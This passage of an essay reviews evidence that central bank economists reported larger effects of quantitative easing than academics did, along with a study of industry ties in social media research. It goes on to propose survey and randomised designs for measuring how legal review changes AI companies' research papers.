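Central bank economists are more like AI companies' researchers than academic doctors are, because they work for the institution whose actions they study. *Fifty shades of QE* (Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues, 2021) compared central bank economists' findings with academics' findings on quantitative easing (QE), in which a central bank creates money to buy bonds and so support the economy. It covered 54 studies of QE and similar policies in the United States, Britain and the euro area.

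On average, papers with a central bank author found that quantitative easing raised economic output by 1.75% at its peak, compared with 1.00% in papers without one. All the central bank papers that assessed statistical significance found a significant effect on output, but only half of the academic ones did. Central bankers also described their results more favourably in their abstracts. The result on tone depends on a word list the researchers compiled themselves, and they found no significant difference with two standard lists.

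Central bankers who reported larger effects on output also had better careers afterwards. An increase of one standard deviation in the reported effect was associated with a rise of about half a rank, for example halfway from economist to senior economist. This result comes from only 33 cases and disappears when the sample includes authors with no recorded job change.

#### What managers did

The researchers also surveyed the heads of research at 54 central banks and received 24 usable replies. Managers reviewed every paper before release at nine banks, and reviewed papers at least sometimes at 21. The head of research always had to approve papers at 16 banks, and the bank's board was involved at least sometimes at eight. The survey had no question specifically about lawyers.

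At 18 banks, managers could at least sometimes reject a paper because its results were "not robust or not significant". If managers reject papers that find no clear effect of QE, the remaining papers will show larger effects on average, which could produce part of the gap even if no one is trying to protect the bank's policy. An AI company could distort its published record in the same way by rejecting "inconclusive" safety studies. However, the banks that answered the survey were mostly not the ones whose economists had written the QE papers, so it is uncertain how much of the gap this explains.

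#### Other explanations for the gap

People who believe central banks are powerful may be more likely to work for one. Central bankers also used different economic models, but the gap remained when Fabo and colleagues accounted for this. It also remained among published papers, so differences in quality probably do not explain it. Academics have their own reason to exaggerate, because journals prefer clear results, but that should have made their estimates of QE's effects larger.

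The leaders of Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, criticised quantitative easing (QE), and its economists found smaller effects of QE on output than academics did. This is what one would expect if researchers followed their managers' views, but only two Bundesbank papers estimated the effect on output. The researchers who made this comparison call their evidence inconclusive and do not claim that central bank research is biased.

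Weale and Wieladek (2023), in *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited*, challenged the main result. When they used methods that give less weight to extreme estimates, the gap in the size of the effects shrank by more than half and was no longer statistically significant, though the difference in tone remained. Both men had worked at the Bank of England and had written papers in the sample, so they had a personal interest in the answer, but anyone can repeat their calculation from the published data.

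In a reply, also titled *Fifty shades of QE*, Fabo, Jancokova and colleagues (2023) argued that the extreme estimates came from credible papers that leading central bankers had cited in speeches. They also compared the two groups at many points in the range of estimates, not just the middle. Central bankers' estimates were higher at every point, but at most points the difference was not significant.

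The reply gives a good reason to care about the extreme papers, since they influenced policy, but it does not show that a typical central bank paper exaggerates. Together, the two analyses suggest that much of the gap comes from a few papers with very large effects.

Even a clear gap would not show whether an author, a manager or the choice of topic had caused it. Outsiders rarely learn of a specific intervention, but Fabo's team cite a report in *The Economist* that senior World Bank officials blocked a study suggesting that elites in poor countries had diverted foreign aid to offshore accounts. The study had already passed internal peer review, and the bank released it in 2020 after a long delay.

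### Industry ties in technology research

Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They looked for authors who had recently worked for Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, received money from them, or written papers with their employees. They found such ties for 49% of the papers, but a reader could identify a tie from the paper itself in only 20%.

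A tie is much weaker than control, so the 49% does not mean that companies influenced half of the findings. A paper about X would count if one of its authors had received a Microsoft grant three years earlier, even if nobody at Microsoft had read the paper. The true share of papers with ties may be higher than 49%, though. When the researchers checked journal editors' CVs, they found that public records had revealed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded the editors.

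The researchers compared topics but did not test whether papers with ties reached more favourable conclusions. Ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms work. This could mean companies direct attention towards users' behaviour and away from their products. Companies may also choose scientists who already study users, or those scientists may need the companies' data more. The study does not show which of these explanations apply.

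A company has less need to edit scientists' findings if it can influence which questions they study, as Meta and the tobacco companies did.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting extensive industry influence in computer science. One of the studies they cite, by Maarten Bosten and Bennett Kleinberg, examined conflicts of interest in language processing research published between 2000 and 2024. Such studies can show how many authors work for AI companies, but an author's affiliation does not show whether or how the company's lawyers changed the draft.

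### How to measure legal review of AI papers

None of the studies described here measured the effect of legal review on AI papers. The best-known evidence comes from individual cases such as the extraction paper. Researchers could start with an inexpensive survey, like the one of central banks, asking AI companies how often lawyers review papers, whether the lawyers may rewrite them, and how many papers they stop. Companies might answer more frankly if the researchers promised to publish only totals, though those with the strictest review might not answer at all.

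A better study would compare drafts from several companies. The companies would let outside scientists randomly sample all the papers that entered review in a past year, including any that were never published. Leaving out unpublished papers would repeat the weakness of the 1994–95 trial sample. Using past papers also avoids the risk that lawyers would behave better if they knew their reviews were being studied.

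For each paper, the scientists would need the version the lawyers received, the version they approved, and any record of their requests. Two readers who did not know which version came first would rate how strongly each one stated its main findings and note any missing result. They would judge whole passages rather than count words, because in the central bank study the answer could change with the word list. Comparing the drafts from immediately before and after legal review would exclude most changes that colleagues had suggested earlier.

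The readers would also have to decide whether each change corrected an error. For example, a lawyer who removes an unsupported legal conclusion makes the claim weaker but more accurate. A separate group of lawyers and scientists could judge this from the two passages and the evidence, without knowing the company.

It would help to compare how lawyers edit findings about their own company's products with how they edit findings about competitors' products. If they softened criticism of their own company's model much more often, they might be protecting the company's reputation, but they might also be responding to legal risk, which can be greater for statements about a company's own product.

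#### A randomised test

A company can't tell from old drafts what would have happened under different rules, but it could compare two review procedures by randomly assigning new papers to them. Lawyers could edit the papers in one group but only comment on those in the other. They would check every paper for breaches of law, so nobody would lose any legal protection.

Suppose the main finding was weakened without good reason in 25% of the papers that lawyers edited and 10% of the papers they only commented on. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, a company would need about 100 papers in each group. If it sends its lawyers 200 papers a year, it could finish the test in about a year. If the difference were smaller, the company would need many more papers or would have to combine its results with another company's.

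Neither study would detect a finding that the author had softened before the lawyers saw it, or a project that nobody started. The greatest obstacle is access to documents. Danish researchers could use freedom of information law to get trial documents from public committees, but such laws generally do not cover a private company's drafts. A company that agreed to take part would also have to give up any veto over the results.

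University co-authors may offer a way around this, since some will have kept the draft that went to the company's lawyers and could compare it with the published paper if their agreements allow it. But companies may change joint papers less than papers written only by employees, because an outside co-author can refuse a change without risking their job. A study of joint papers would then underestimate how much lawyers change employee-only papers.
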